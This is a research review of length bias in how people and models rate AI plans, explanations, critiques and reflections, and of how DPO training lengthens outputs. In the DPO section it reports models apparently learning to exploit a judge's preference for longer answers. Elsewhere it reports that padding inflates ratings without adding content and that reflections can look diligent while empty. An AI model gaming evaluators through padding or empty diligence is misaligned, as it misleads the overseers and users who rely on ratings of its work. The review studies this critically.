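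GPT-5 wrote the solutions to 27 problems in arithmetic, factual questions and logic. The researchers kept only problems whose solutions reached the right answer in all six formats, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in class. Each participant saw all six formats and had to mark the faulty step or say there was none. A false alarm means reporting an error in a solution that has none.

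| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Planted error located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats, while plain reasoning helps them check the work. The evidence for the preference is weak. Of the 50 participants, 13 (26%) preferred Plan-and-Solve and 11 (22%) preferred plain reasoning, a difference of two people. Answers to more specific questions were further apart but favoured different formats. Asked which format gave them the most confidence in a decision, 16 people named Plan-and-Solve, 15 named Least-to-Most and 4 named plain reasoning. Asked which made the steps easiest to understand, 21 named plain reasoning and 11 named Plan-and-Solve.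 A visible plan may therefore give people confidence without seeming clearer to them.

The difference in checking is partly convincing. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% match 2 and 5 people out of 26, and a gap of three people could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance. However, Least-to-Most did nearly as well as plain reasoning on that measure, so structure in general does not seem to make errors harder to locate. Plan-and-Solve in particular may have done so, perhaps because an error in the execution sits far from the part of the plan it belongs to.

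The study does not show that length caused any of this. Each format came from a different prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail. A solution that states its plan before carrying it out will often be longer than one that does not, so any preference for Plan-and-Solve could be a preference for length, structure or both. Participants were also judging finished solutions rather than plans they had to follow.

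### Whether more reasoning persuades people more

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) cites older research on persuasion (Chaiken, 1980; Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) for the finding that people accept longer or more elaborate messages more readily. The usual explanation is that people use length as a shortcut and assume an argument with many points is sound instead of weighing each one.

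Chen, Gao and Liang tested this with 752 people who played the part of hiring managers. Participants saw a candidate's scores for education and experience, made a decision, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned $0.075 for each correct decision. After 20 candidates, they began to see a third score, for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

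One group saw only the AI's recommendation, another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version with three separate arguments for the same conclusion. In the researchers' published example, the brief version has about 60 words and the extensive one about 180. The brief version keeps only the first argument of the extensive one, so the comparison changes the amount of reasoning but not its style or conclusion.

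Without the extra score, participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% when they saw the brief version and 90.7% when they saw the extensive one. With the extra score, agreement was 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. Seeing some reasoning clearly raised agreement when participants had the extra score, but tripling the reasoning's length added almost nothing. Because the AI lacked this score, the higher agreement reduced how much the score helped people. It raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for those who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 and 15.0 points for those who saw the brief and extensive versions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* reports a similar effect for ordinary questions, where explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers whether the answers were right or wrong.

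Chen, Gao and Liang point out that the lack of a difference between brief and extensive reasoning contradicts the prediction from persuasion research. However, an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) supports that prediction. In it, 179 people read an explanation of an AI's answer that was long, short or reduced to a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. People were more confident in the AI's answer when the explanation was longer.

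The extra words did not make people's confidence more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, which is no real difference. They conclude that people treated length as a sign of accuracy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing length bias as the report defines it, although people rated their confidence in an answer rather than choosing between texts.

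The two results may be compatible. The brief reasoning in the hiring study was already about as long as some of the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used. Length may matter up to a few dozen words and then stop mattering, much as the preference for longer chatbot answers in PARIKSHA levelled off. The hiring managers may also have been more attentive because they earned money for correct decisions, whereas participants in the other study received a fixed fee. The idea that personal stakes change the effect of length is at least as old as Petty and Cacioppo's paper "The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality". Comparing these two studies can't test that idea because they differ in too many other ways. For instance, the hiring managers had committed to a decision before they saw any reasoning.

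*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding explanations to GPT-4o's plans made no significant difference to trust. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program and were always correct. The others came from GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. Before learning whether a plan was correct, people rated their trust in the conventional planner at 5.7 out of 7 and in GPT-4o at 4.0. When people could ask GPT-4o to rewrite part of a plan, trust rose from 3.9 to 4.5, but the sample was so small that this increase could be due to chance.

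People judged the plans more accurately with explanations, getting 1.76 out of 2 right instead of 1.52. This is weaker evidence for explanations than it sounds, because the explanations stated whether the plan was correct and people gave their verdict after reading them. When GPT-4o's plans had no explanations, people had to decide before they were told. Surprisingly, people still got about one verdict in eight wrong with explanations.

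At much greater lengths, people seem to dislike reading a model's reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had groups of 25 people rate different accounts of how a model reached an answer. One group read the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model known for writing at length before it answers, and another read summaries of under 100 words. On a five-point scale for how easily they could follow each step, people gave the raw reasoning 3.5 and the summaries 4.5. They also found the raw reasoning far more frustrating. The summaries also changed the order and wording of the reasoning, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of length. The raw reasoning was still the best training material for three of the four models tested.

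### A hypothesis: who bears the cost of length

Why would people prefer shorter plans in Planorama when they so often prefer longer chatbot answers? One hypothesis is that it depends on who has to do the work, since paid raters who only read a plan bear little of the cost of its extra steps and may take them as a sign of thoroughness. No study here tests this directly, but it can be stated precisely enough to test:

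$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big((v_B - v_A) + (\lambda - c)(n_B - n_A)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the value of a plan's content to the rater, $n$ is its number of steps, and $\lambda$ is now the appeal of an extra step in itself. The new term $c$ is the burden the rater expects from each step. The hypothesis is that $c$ is larger for people who will carry out the plan, and that for them it outweighs $\lambda$.

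In the flight example, Plan B has the same content as Plan A but seven more steps. Suppose 60% of people who only read the plans choose Plan B, which makes $\lambda - c$ about 0.06 per step. If having to carry out the plan raises $c$ by 0.1, the share who choose Plan B falls to 43%, and the apparent preference for length becomes a preference for brevity. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small increase in $c$ could reverse the result.

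Several findings fit the idea that length may appeal less to people who have to carry out a plan or are paid for being right. Participants in Planorama knew that they would have to follow a plan against the clock, and they preferred fewer steps. The hiring managers, who were paid for being right, were no more persuaded by extensive reasoning than by brief reasoning. The people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues received a fixed fee and had nothing to carry out, and longer explanations made them more confident. The models that judged plans in Planorama also had nothing to carry out, and they preferred more steps in trivia. The finding about models is weak support, since a reward model's preferences reflect its training data and not any effort it expects to make.

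Some evidence also suggests that the effect of length changes when the same text becomes harder to take in. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA (2020)* compared explanations that people read on a screen with ones they heard. Longer explanations helped people detect an AI's errors better than concise ones did when read, but made them worse at it when heard. Unlike readers, listeners can't skim and have to remember what they hear. The study measured how well people spotted errors, though, not which explanations they preferred.

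The edits people made to plans in the study by He and colleagues fit the hypothesis less well. These people did not have to carry out the plans, yet they still deleted more steps than they added. Reading and checking a long plan may by itself take enough effort to make people shorten it, in which case the two kinds of rater would differ less than the hypothesis suggests. Some of the deleted steps may also have been wrong.

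Some features of Planorama weaken the case. Its participants got a random plan whatever they chose, so choosing the shorter one did not save them any work, though they may have chosen as if it would. More importantly, Planorama asked them which plan would help people answer "more accurately and quickly". That question gives people a reason to favour a short plan, whether or not they will have to follow it. The study also had no group that compared the same plans without using any, so it cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the question or of the plans.

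Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only which plans people like. Expecting to follow a plan did not make Planorama's participants good at identifying the helpful one. GPT-4o did slightly better than they did, by seven points in maths and less than one in trivia. Balepur and colleagues suggest from this that outsiders might judge helpfulness with less bias, but the lead could be due to chance.

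Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving two randomly assigned groups the same pairs of plans and asking both the same question, with no mention of speed. One group would have to carry out whichever plan they chose, and the other would only read and rate. Some pairs should differ only in padding, like Plans A and B, so that the shorter plan loses nothing of value. If the hypothesis is right, the people who have to do the work will choose the padded plan less often. If both groups choose it equally often, the result in Planorama more likely occurred because its plans were already short or because its question rewarded speed.

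## Studies of reflections and critiques

The people in Planorama expected to follow the plans they judged, but an agent's reflection usually has no human user, so a rater loses only some reading time if it is too long. If people tolerate length more when it doesn't burden them, length bias is likely in ratings of reflections. But few studies have people rate reflections, so the best human evidence comes from critiques.

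### Contractors' ratings of CriticGPT

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find errors in ChatGPT's code. Its critiques quoted passages of the code and explained what was wrong with each. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, so that most programs had at least one known problem. The contractors then compared four critiques of the same program. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or invented a problem, and on how concise it was and how good it was overall. The researchers instructed them to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score highly on it.

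Longer critiques caught more bugs, but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. Some of this is expected simply because longer critiques make more claims. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim in a critique has a 20% chance of naming the bug and a 10% chance of being false, independently of the other claims. A critique with two claims then catches the bug 36% of the time and contains something false 19% of the time. With five claims, the figures are 67% and 41%. A rater could reasonably prefer either critique, depending on how much harm a false alarm does.

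To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program, forcing the model to start another highlight where it would have stopped. They then picked the candidate with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(c) = r(c) + m\,h(c)$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $h(c)$ is its number of highlights, and $m$ is the length modifier. Suppose one critique has three highlights and a reward of 1.2, and another has five highlights and a reward of 0.9. The rule picks the shorter one if $m$ is 0.1 (1.5 against 1.4) and the longer one if $m$ is 0.2 (1.9 against 1.8).

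McAleese and colleagues tried four values of $m$, which gave critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. More comprehensive critiques also contained more false claims and nitpicks. The researchers used four highlights as their default, but they did not know which tradeoff would be best for producing training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better tradeoff than CriticGPT did alone at any setting of $m$. They often deleted comments and less often added them.

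It is hard to say whether the contractors had a length bias. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In the training data, human critiques averaged 126 tokens, while model critiques averaged 226 or 310, depending on the part of the data. But the models also caught more bugs, and McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Measuring length bias would require comparing long and short critiques that caught the same bugs and made the same mistakes.

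There is some evidence that preference training does not necessarily make critiques longer. With the same selection procedure, CriticGPT's critiques averaged two to five highlights, while those from ordinary ChatGPT averaged four to seven. The instruction to value concision may have helped, though raters who mark down nitpicks would also push a model towards fewer comments. However, without the search for longer candidates, CriticGPT was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT on the naturally occurring bugs. The researchers attribute this partly to CriticGPT's caution and partly to its having less training.

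A critique that raters like may still not help them. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early model did not significantly help them.

### Padding a review without adding content

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested how adding length without new content affects ratings of scientific paper reviews, a related kind of text. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them by hand from an average of 268 words to 755. The padding repeated section headings, the review's own summary or the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

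The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. When the researchers paired raters of the two versions, the padded review had the higher score in 64% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. The extra text was designed to be worthless, so the whole effect is length bias. Ordinary preference data cannot isolate this bias. If the effect were linear in length, the weight of length itself, $\lambda$, would be about 0.0012 per word.

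Padding raised scores most on whether a review "covers all the required aspects", by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale. It added 0.25 to 0.37 points on the other criteria, which were understanding of the paper, support for claims and constructive feedback. So people seem to take length as a sign of coverage especially. This casts some doubt on CriticGPT's comprehensiveness scores, although its contractors had a known bug to check for.

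Each of Goldberg and colleagues' raters saw only one version of a review, so they could not notice that a much shorter one made the same points. But CriticGPT's contractors compared four critiques side by side and had to score concision. Comparing critiques and scoring concision probably both make padding less effective, though neither study tested that.

### Rewarding reflections for a successful retry

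A critique of someone else's work helps a reader judge that work, whereas an agent's reflection is meant to change what the agent does next. A rater can check a critique's claim against the code it quotes and delete the claim if it is wrong. But even a rater who studies the whole trajectory can only guess whether a reflection's advice will help. The agent that wrote the reflection may also still have the misunderstanding that caused the failure.

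One way around the problem is to ignore how the reflection reads and reward it only if the next attempt succeeds. Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, did this with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model failed a task, it wrote a reflection and tried again with the reflection in view. If the retry succeeded, the training method rewarded only the tokens of the reflection and not those of the answer. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several reflections on the same failure:

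$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if the retry after reflection $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. $\bar{R}$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that reflection. If two of eight reflections lead to success, those two each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the others each get about −0.58.

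An empty sentence in a successful reflection gets the same credit as the useful ones, much as the empty steps of Plan B would under DPO. But here an empty sentence doesn't make success more likely, so there is no general reason for training to favour it. With human ratings, padding can be rewarded just for impressing the rater.

Bensal and colleagues observed that reflections became shorter, clearer and less repetitive after training. Their evidence is thin, since they show only one reflection from before training and one from after, and give no token counts with the comparison. The prompt asked for a "short explanation" both before and after training, so its wording alone cannot explain the change, but part of the change may come from the models learning to follow that instruction better. The researchers leave open when a concise reflection works better than a long one.

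Performance clearly improved. On function calling, where a model must pick the right tool and fill in its parameters, Qwen-2-7B's score on the second try rose from 69.4% to 77.3%. Most of that gain was already present on the first try, before the model had written any reflection:

| Qwen-2-7B on function calling | First try | Second try, after reflection | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
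| Before training | 66.4% | 69.4% | 9% |
| After training | 72.2% | 77.3% | 18% |

The first-try score rose by 5.8 points, which accounts for most of the 7.9-point rise on the second try. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the model's reasoning in general. But the share of failures that the model corrected on its second try also doubled. The second-try scores include gains that a second attempt without a reflection would have made by luck, so they overstate what the reflections contributed.

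### How often reflection improves the next attempt

The comparison with a plain retry matters because models often succeed the second time without advice. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose obvious answers are wrong. Each question had to be new to the test, have one correct answer and tempt people towards a wrong one. The models reflected on the questions that broke these rules, then replaced them.

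The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, and a little over a quarter of the replacements succeeded. Of the replacements that failed, however, 85.36% broke the same kind of rule as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of 74.69%, so the models repeated their mistakes only about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts.

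Weatherhead and colleagues also tried a plain retry with no reflection, which did about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection, keywords and step-by-step instructions. The third kind, explaining the error, did somewhat better. One model, o4-mini, proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads and argued that it was not in the test, although it was. After reflecting, the model repeated both the argument and the riddle. Its reflection correctly restated the rule against copying, so someone who read only the reflection could easily have rated it highly.

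In an earlier experiment, fuller reflections helped more. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, had nine models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and retry the ones they got wrong. GPT-4 scored 78.6% at first and 82.7% after a plain retry. It scored 83.2% with a list of error keywords, 87.6% with an explanation of the error, and 93.2% with six kinds of feedback combined.

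But the models wrote these reflections after seeing the correct answer. The researchers removed the answer from the text, yet a worked solution still points towards it. A longer reflection can carry more hints, so the results do not show that an agent without the answer should write more. Even with hints, more text did not always help. The combined version contained all the others, but three of the nine models scored lower with it than with the best single kind of feedback. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.5% with the combined version, almost the same as the 81.3% it scored on a plain retry.

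People seem to revise their answers more successfully than models do. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models the same tasks, then showed them an earlier answer with a short comment and let them revise it. The tasks were rating film reviews, matching answers to maths questions with the reasoning behind them, and working out the order of events. People improved on all three, while no model improved consistently and all five got worse at rating film reviews.

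In a further test on the maths task, the researchers told the models whether their first answer was right, but not what the correct answer was. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5%, whereas ordinary reflection had lowered it to 79.1%. Much of the benefit came from models keeping answers that were already correct. When told that their answer was wrong, models found the right one between 17% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing among the other three options would have succeeded 33% of the time.

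An important weakness of the comparison is that the prompt asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and the harm shrank, though some remained. People's average first ratings were also less accurate than the models', which left people more room to improve.

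Regular reflections can also look diligent but fail because they contain little of substance. Huang (2026), in *ReFlect*, had two models with about 70 billion parameters pause every three steps to check their work against a five-point list. Huang examined 100 of these reflections and found that 90 were stock statements that everything was on track. Reflection changed the answer in one of 60 runs for one model and none of 60 for the other. It also used so much of the output limit that a quarter of one model's runs were cut off.

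In a larger comparison on the same kinds of tasks, Huang found that Reflexion, which uses feedback from the environment, averaged 19.2% for the two models. Plain step-by-step reasoning averaged 15.0%, and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, averaged 13.4%. Along with the results from Tao and colleagues, this suggests that a reflection needs some outside information about the failure, and that a longer reflection cannot make up for the lack of it.

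### Whether longer reflections are better, and what people think of them

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a reflection's length. A model reflects on a finished attempt in two to five bullet points. It then writes a new attempt without seeing the reflection, and a copy of the model that can see the reflection scores each token. Training moves the model towards the tokens that the copy considers more likely. The final model no longer needs reflections, so its scores measure how much it learned from them, not how much they would help an immediate retry.

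| Reflections used in training | AIME'24 (maths) | WebShop (online shopping) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to five points | 73.3% | 64.7% | 92 |
| More than ten points | 70.0% | 60.3% | not given |
| Same generic advice every time | 67.8% | 57.2% | 85 |
| Reflections on other problems | 66.5% | 55.8% | 92 |
| Only whether the attempt succeeded | 67.2% | 56.8% | 12 |
| None | 65.8% | 54.2% | 0 |

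Reflections written for other problems were almost exactly as long as those written for the problem at hand, but barely beat having none. This is good evidence that reflections help because of their content. Reflections with more than ten points did better than none but worse than short ones. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, the gap between long and short is one problem, so the similar gap on WebShop is more convincing. Liu and colleagues suggest that long reflections introduce noise or conflicting advice. If so, the harm comes from bad extra content, and the test does not show what harmless padding would do.

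The same study is one of the few in which people rated reflections. Two doctoral students labelled 100 reflections as effective, redundant or detrimental, without knowing where each one came from. To count as effective, a reflection had to give a specific diagnosis that the model could act on. The students agreed closely, rating 68% to 74% as effective, 18% to 22% as redundant and 8% to 10% as detrimental. When the model reflected on 50 problems it had first got wrong, it then succeeded 52% to 58% of the time.

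These ratings suggest that informed people can recognise redundancy when asked to rate it. They don't show whether the raters had a length bias, because Liu and colleagues did not vary the length of the reflections or relate it to the labels. There were also only two raters, both experts, and less expert raters might find advice such as "check the arithmetic carefully" useful. Such generic advice made up 42% of the reflections that the researchers classed as unsuccessful.

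No published study appears to compare people's ratings of agents' reflections of different lengths. The experiment with padded reviews gives some reason to expect that people would favour longer reflections, especially if they saw one at a time and had to judge how thorough it was. Researchers could test this directly with the same design, by padding each reflection with restatements of the task and asking separate groups to rate the original and padded versions. They could then run the agent's next attempt with each version to see whether the padding affected task success.

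## How preference training makes plans and reflections longer

A preference for length can be too small to notice in the data and still make a trained model write much longer text. If longer texts win slightly more often in the labels, training lengthens the model's output until the penalty for moving away from the reference model stops it. DPO's loss may also contribute because it adds up each text's score token by token, so long texts can get larger scores than short ones. Nearly all the growth researchers have measured is in ordinary answers, and the claim that plans and reflections also grow is mostly inference.

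### From a small preference to a doubled plan

Preference training raises the expected reward $r$, the score implied by raters' choices. It also penalises drift from the reference model, by $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The best balance between the two has a known form, which Park and colleagues use as their starting point:

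$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Apart from this constant, training multiplies each text's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of a text's probability to its rival's by about 2.7.

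As in the earlier formula, suppose the reward is $q + \lambda\ell$, the value of a plan's content plus $\lambda$ for each of its $\ell$ tokens. If $q$ is unrelated to length, it drops out when we add up all plans of the same length. The new distribution of lengths is then the old one multiplied by $e^{\lambda\ell/\beta}$. If the old lengths followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$, completing the square gives

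$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_\ell^2} + \frac{\lambda\ell}{\beta}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\ell-\mu-\lambda\sigma_\ell^2/\beta\big)^2}{2\sigma_\ell^2}\right)$$

This is the same bell curve, moved up by $\lambda\sigma_\ell^2/\beta$ tokens.

In the flight example, $\lambda$ was about 0.002, so a plan with 100 surplus tokens wins 55% of the time. If the reference model's plans average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the mean rises by $0.002 \times 10{,}000 / 0.1 = 200$ tokens. The average plan doubles from 200 tokens, the length of Plan A, to 400, the length of Plan B. Raters would choose the new plans over the old ones about 60% of the time, although the content is no better.

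Under the same assumptions, a small length gap in the labels can make plans much longer. If raters compare pairs of plans from the reference model, the chosen plans will be longer than the rejected ones by about $\lambda\sigma_\ell^2$ tokens on average, which is 20 tokens here. Training then adds $\lambda\sigma_\ell^2/\beta$ tokens, which is roughly the gap divided by $\beta$, or ten times the gap when $\beta$ is 0.1. For HH, where the gap is 3.9 tokens, this predicts 39 extra tokens on answers that average about 78. For TL;DR, it predicts 27 extra tokens on summaries that average about 37.

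### Where the calculation could go wrong

The calculation assumes that quality does not vary with length. If each extra token also adds real value $\gamma$, as before, the growth is $(\gamma + \lambda)\sigma_\ell^2/\beta$. Some of that growth then reflects real value, but training cannot keep that part without the rest.

It also assumes that every extra token adds the same appeal. In PARIKSHA, the preference for longer answers levelled off and then weakened. A reward with that shape would stop encouraging longer plans once they reached the length where the preference levels off.

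The normal distribution matters too. HH answers have a mean about equal to their standard deviation, and a median well below it, much like an exponential distribution. Very long texts are more common in such a distribution than under a bell curve, so training has more of them to favour. For an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the new mean is

$$\frac{m}{1-\lambda m/\beta}$$

as long as $\lambda m/\beta$ is below 1. The gap in HH puts $\lambda$ at about 0.0007. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the mean would rise from 78 tokens to about 176, well above the 117 that the normal distribution predicts. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the formula has no finite answer, and only a limit on output length would stop the growth.

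Finally, real training usually stops after one or two passes through the data (epochs), which may be well short of the optimum. The calculation gives the direction and rough size of the change, but it cannot predict the result of a particular run.

### How DPO's loss counts tokens

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write DPO's score in this form:

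$$s(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose training has made every token in both flight plans about 1% more probable than under the reference model, a log-ratio of 0.01 per token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the 400-token Plan B scores $0.1 \times 400 \times 0.01 = 0.4$, twice the 0.2 that the 200-token Plan A scores, only because it has twice as many tokens.

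Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen text is longer and underestimates it when the chosen text is shorter. In their view, long chosen texts then contribute more to training, and the model becomes verbose.

One factor in the DPO update works against longer plans. The size of each update includes $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen text's lead in score. If raters chose the longer Plan B, its lead is 0.2 and the factor is 0.45. If they chose the shorter Plan A, its lead is −0.2 and the factor is 0.55, so training pushes harder when the shorter plan wins. But a longer text also adds more tokens to the update, so the net effect on length is not obvious from the formula.

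Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different argument. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two texts and find that the size of the derivative for the chosen text, divided by that for the rejected text, is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

A long text has a tiny probability because that probability is the product of many token probabilities, each below 1. When the chosen text is longer, its probability is therefore usually far smaller than the rejected text's, and one analysis concludes that DPO then concentrates on making the chosen text more likely. When the chosen text is shorter, DPO mainly makes the long rejected text less likely, which does not necessarily make the model write short texts.

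The algebra is correct, but the imbalance depends on the choice of variable. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and a small change in them changes a text's probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the ratio. The two derivatives with respect to the logarithms of the probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO so that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it reaches the same optimum as the formula with $e^{r/\beta}$. If raters don't care about length and quality is unrelated to it, that optimum doesn't make texts longer. The sum over tokens could still lengthen them through the path training takes or the way a model generalises from limited data.

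DPO also does not always make the chosen text more likely. *PGPO* (2025), which applies DPO to agents, notes that the probability of the chosen trajectory may fall during training. The loss can still improve because it depends only on how likely the chosen text is relative to the rejected one. If both become less likely, other texts must become more likely, and the lengths of the chosen and rejected texts do not determine how long those other texts will be.

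The experiments provide better support than the theory. Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. In one set the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model on each. Its average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after training on the long-chosen set and 40.6 after training on the short-chosen set. When they changed the loss to count the same number of tokens from both answers, training on the short-chosen set gave 49.7. The labels were the same, so the unequal token counts seem to have caused the drop. But the drop in benchmark scores doesn't show that preference training makes a model's outputs longer.

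On the full dataset, ordinary DPO raised the average answer length from 262 to 372 tokens, while the modified loss raised it to 339. Equalising the token counts removed 33 of the 110 extra tokens, or 30% of the growth. This is a rough estimate of how much of the growth the ordinary loss causes, since it comes from one model and the modified loss also discards information from the longer text. The remaining 70% is consistent with an effect of the labels, though some of it may be useful detail.

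### Growth measured on ordinary answers

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and TL;DR with three values of $\beta$ and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average the answers were about twice as long as the labelled ones, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, as the formula predicts.

On HH with $\beta$ at 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers even longer but did not raise the win rate. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers and fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

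To find out what drove the growth, they compared how DPO's score related to length in familiar text (answers from the dataset) and unfamiliar text (the trained models' own answers). The score had little or no relation to length in the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation in the models' own answers. They conclude that a preference for length appears when DPO's score is applied to unfamiliar text, and that the model exploits it.

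This evidence is weaker than it looks. A trained model tends to pick tokens that it gives a higher probability than the reference model does, so each token adds to the score on average. Longer answers would therefore score higher even if training had taught the model nothing about length. The calculation from the labels also predicts roughly the observed growth without any effect from unfamiliar text. Both explanations could be partly right, since the labels contain few answers as long as those the trained model writes and so do little to correct the model.

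The growth varies across other runs, as this table shows. All the lengths after DPO come from Lu and colleagues. They trained Pythia to imitate the chosen texts before applying DPO, so the table uses the average length of those texts, as measured by Park and colleagues, as Pythia's starting length.

| Model and preference data | Starting length (tokens) | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | +42% |
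| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | none |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | about 80 | 250 | about three times |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | about 38 | 54 | +42% |

The figure for HH may be too low. Three other training methods in the same comparison also gave 246 to 254 tokens, which suggests that an output limit cut some answers short. HH's skewed lengths may be one reason its answers grew so much more than the TL;DR summaries.

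DPO does not always lengthen answers, as the result for Llama 3 shows. Lu and colleagues attribute the stable length of its answers to the extensive preference training that Meta had already given it. Such a model may have little left to gain from length, and its answers were already long. Liu and colleagues also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO. They tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends to current systems.

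Training with a separate reward model has a similar weakness, because the reward model can learn the preference for length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on HH and found a strong correlation between score and length. A model trained to raise that score could therefore do so by writing more, although the correlation alone does not prove bias, since the longer answers might have been better.

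### Whether a few biased labels are enough

Even in a large dataset, a small number of careless labels can bias a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this for formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed the answers containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in that one used a list, the model preferred the list 51% of the time. The researchers then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one did not. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

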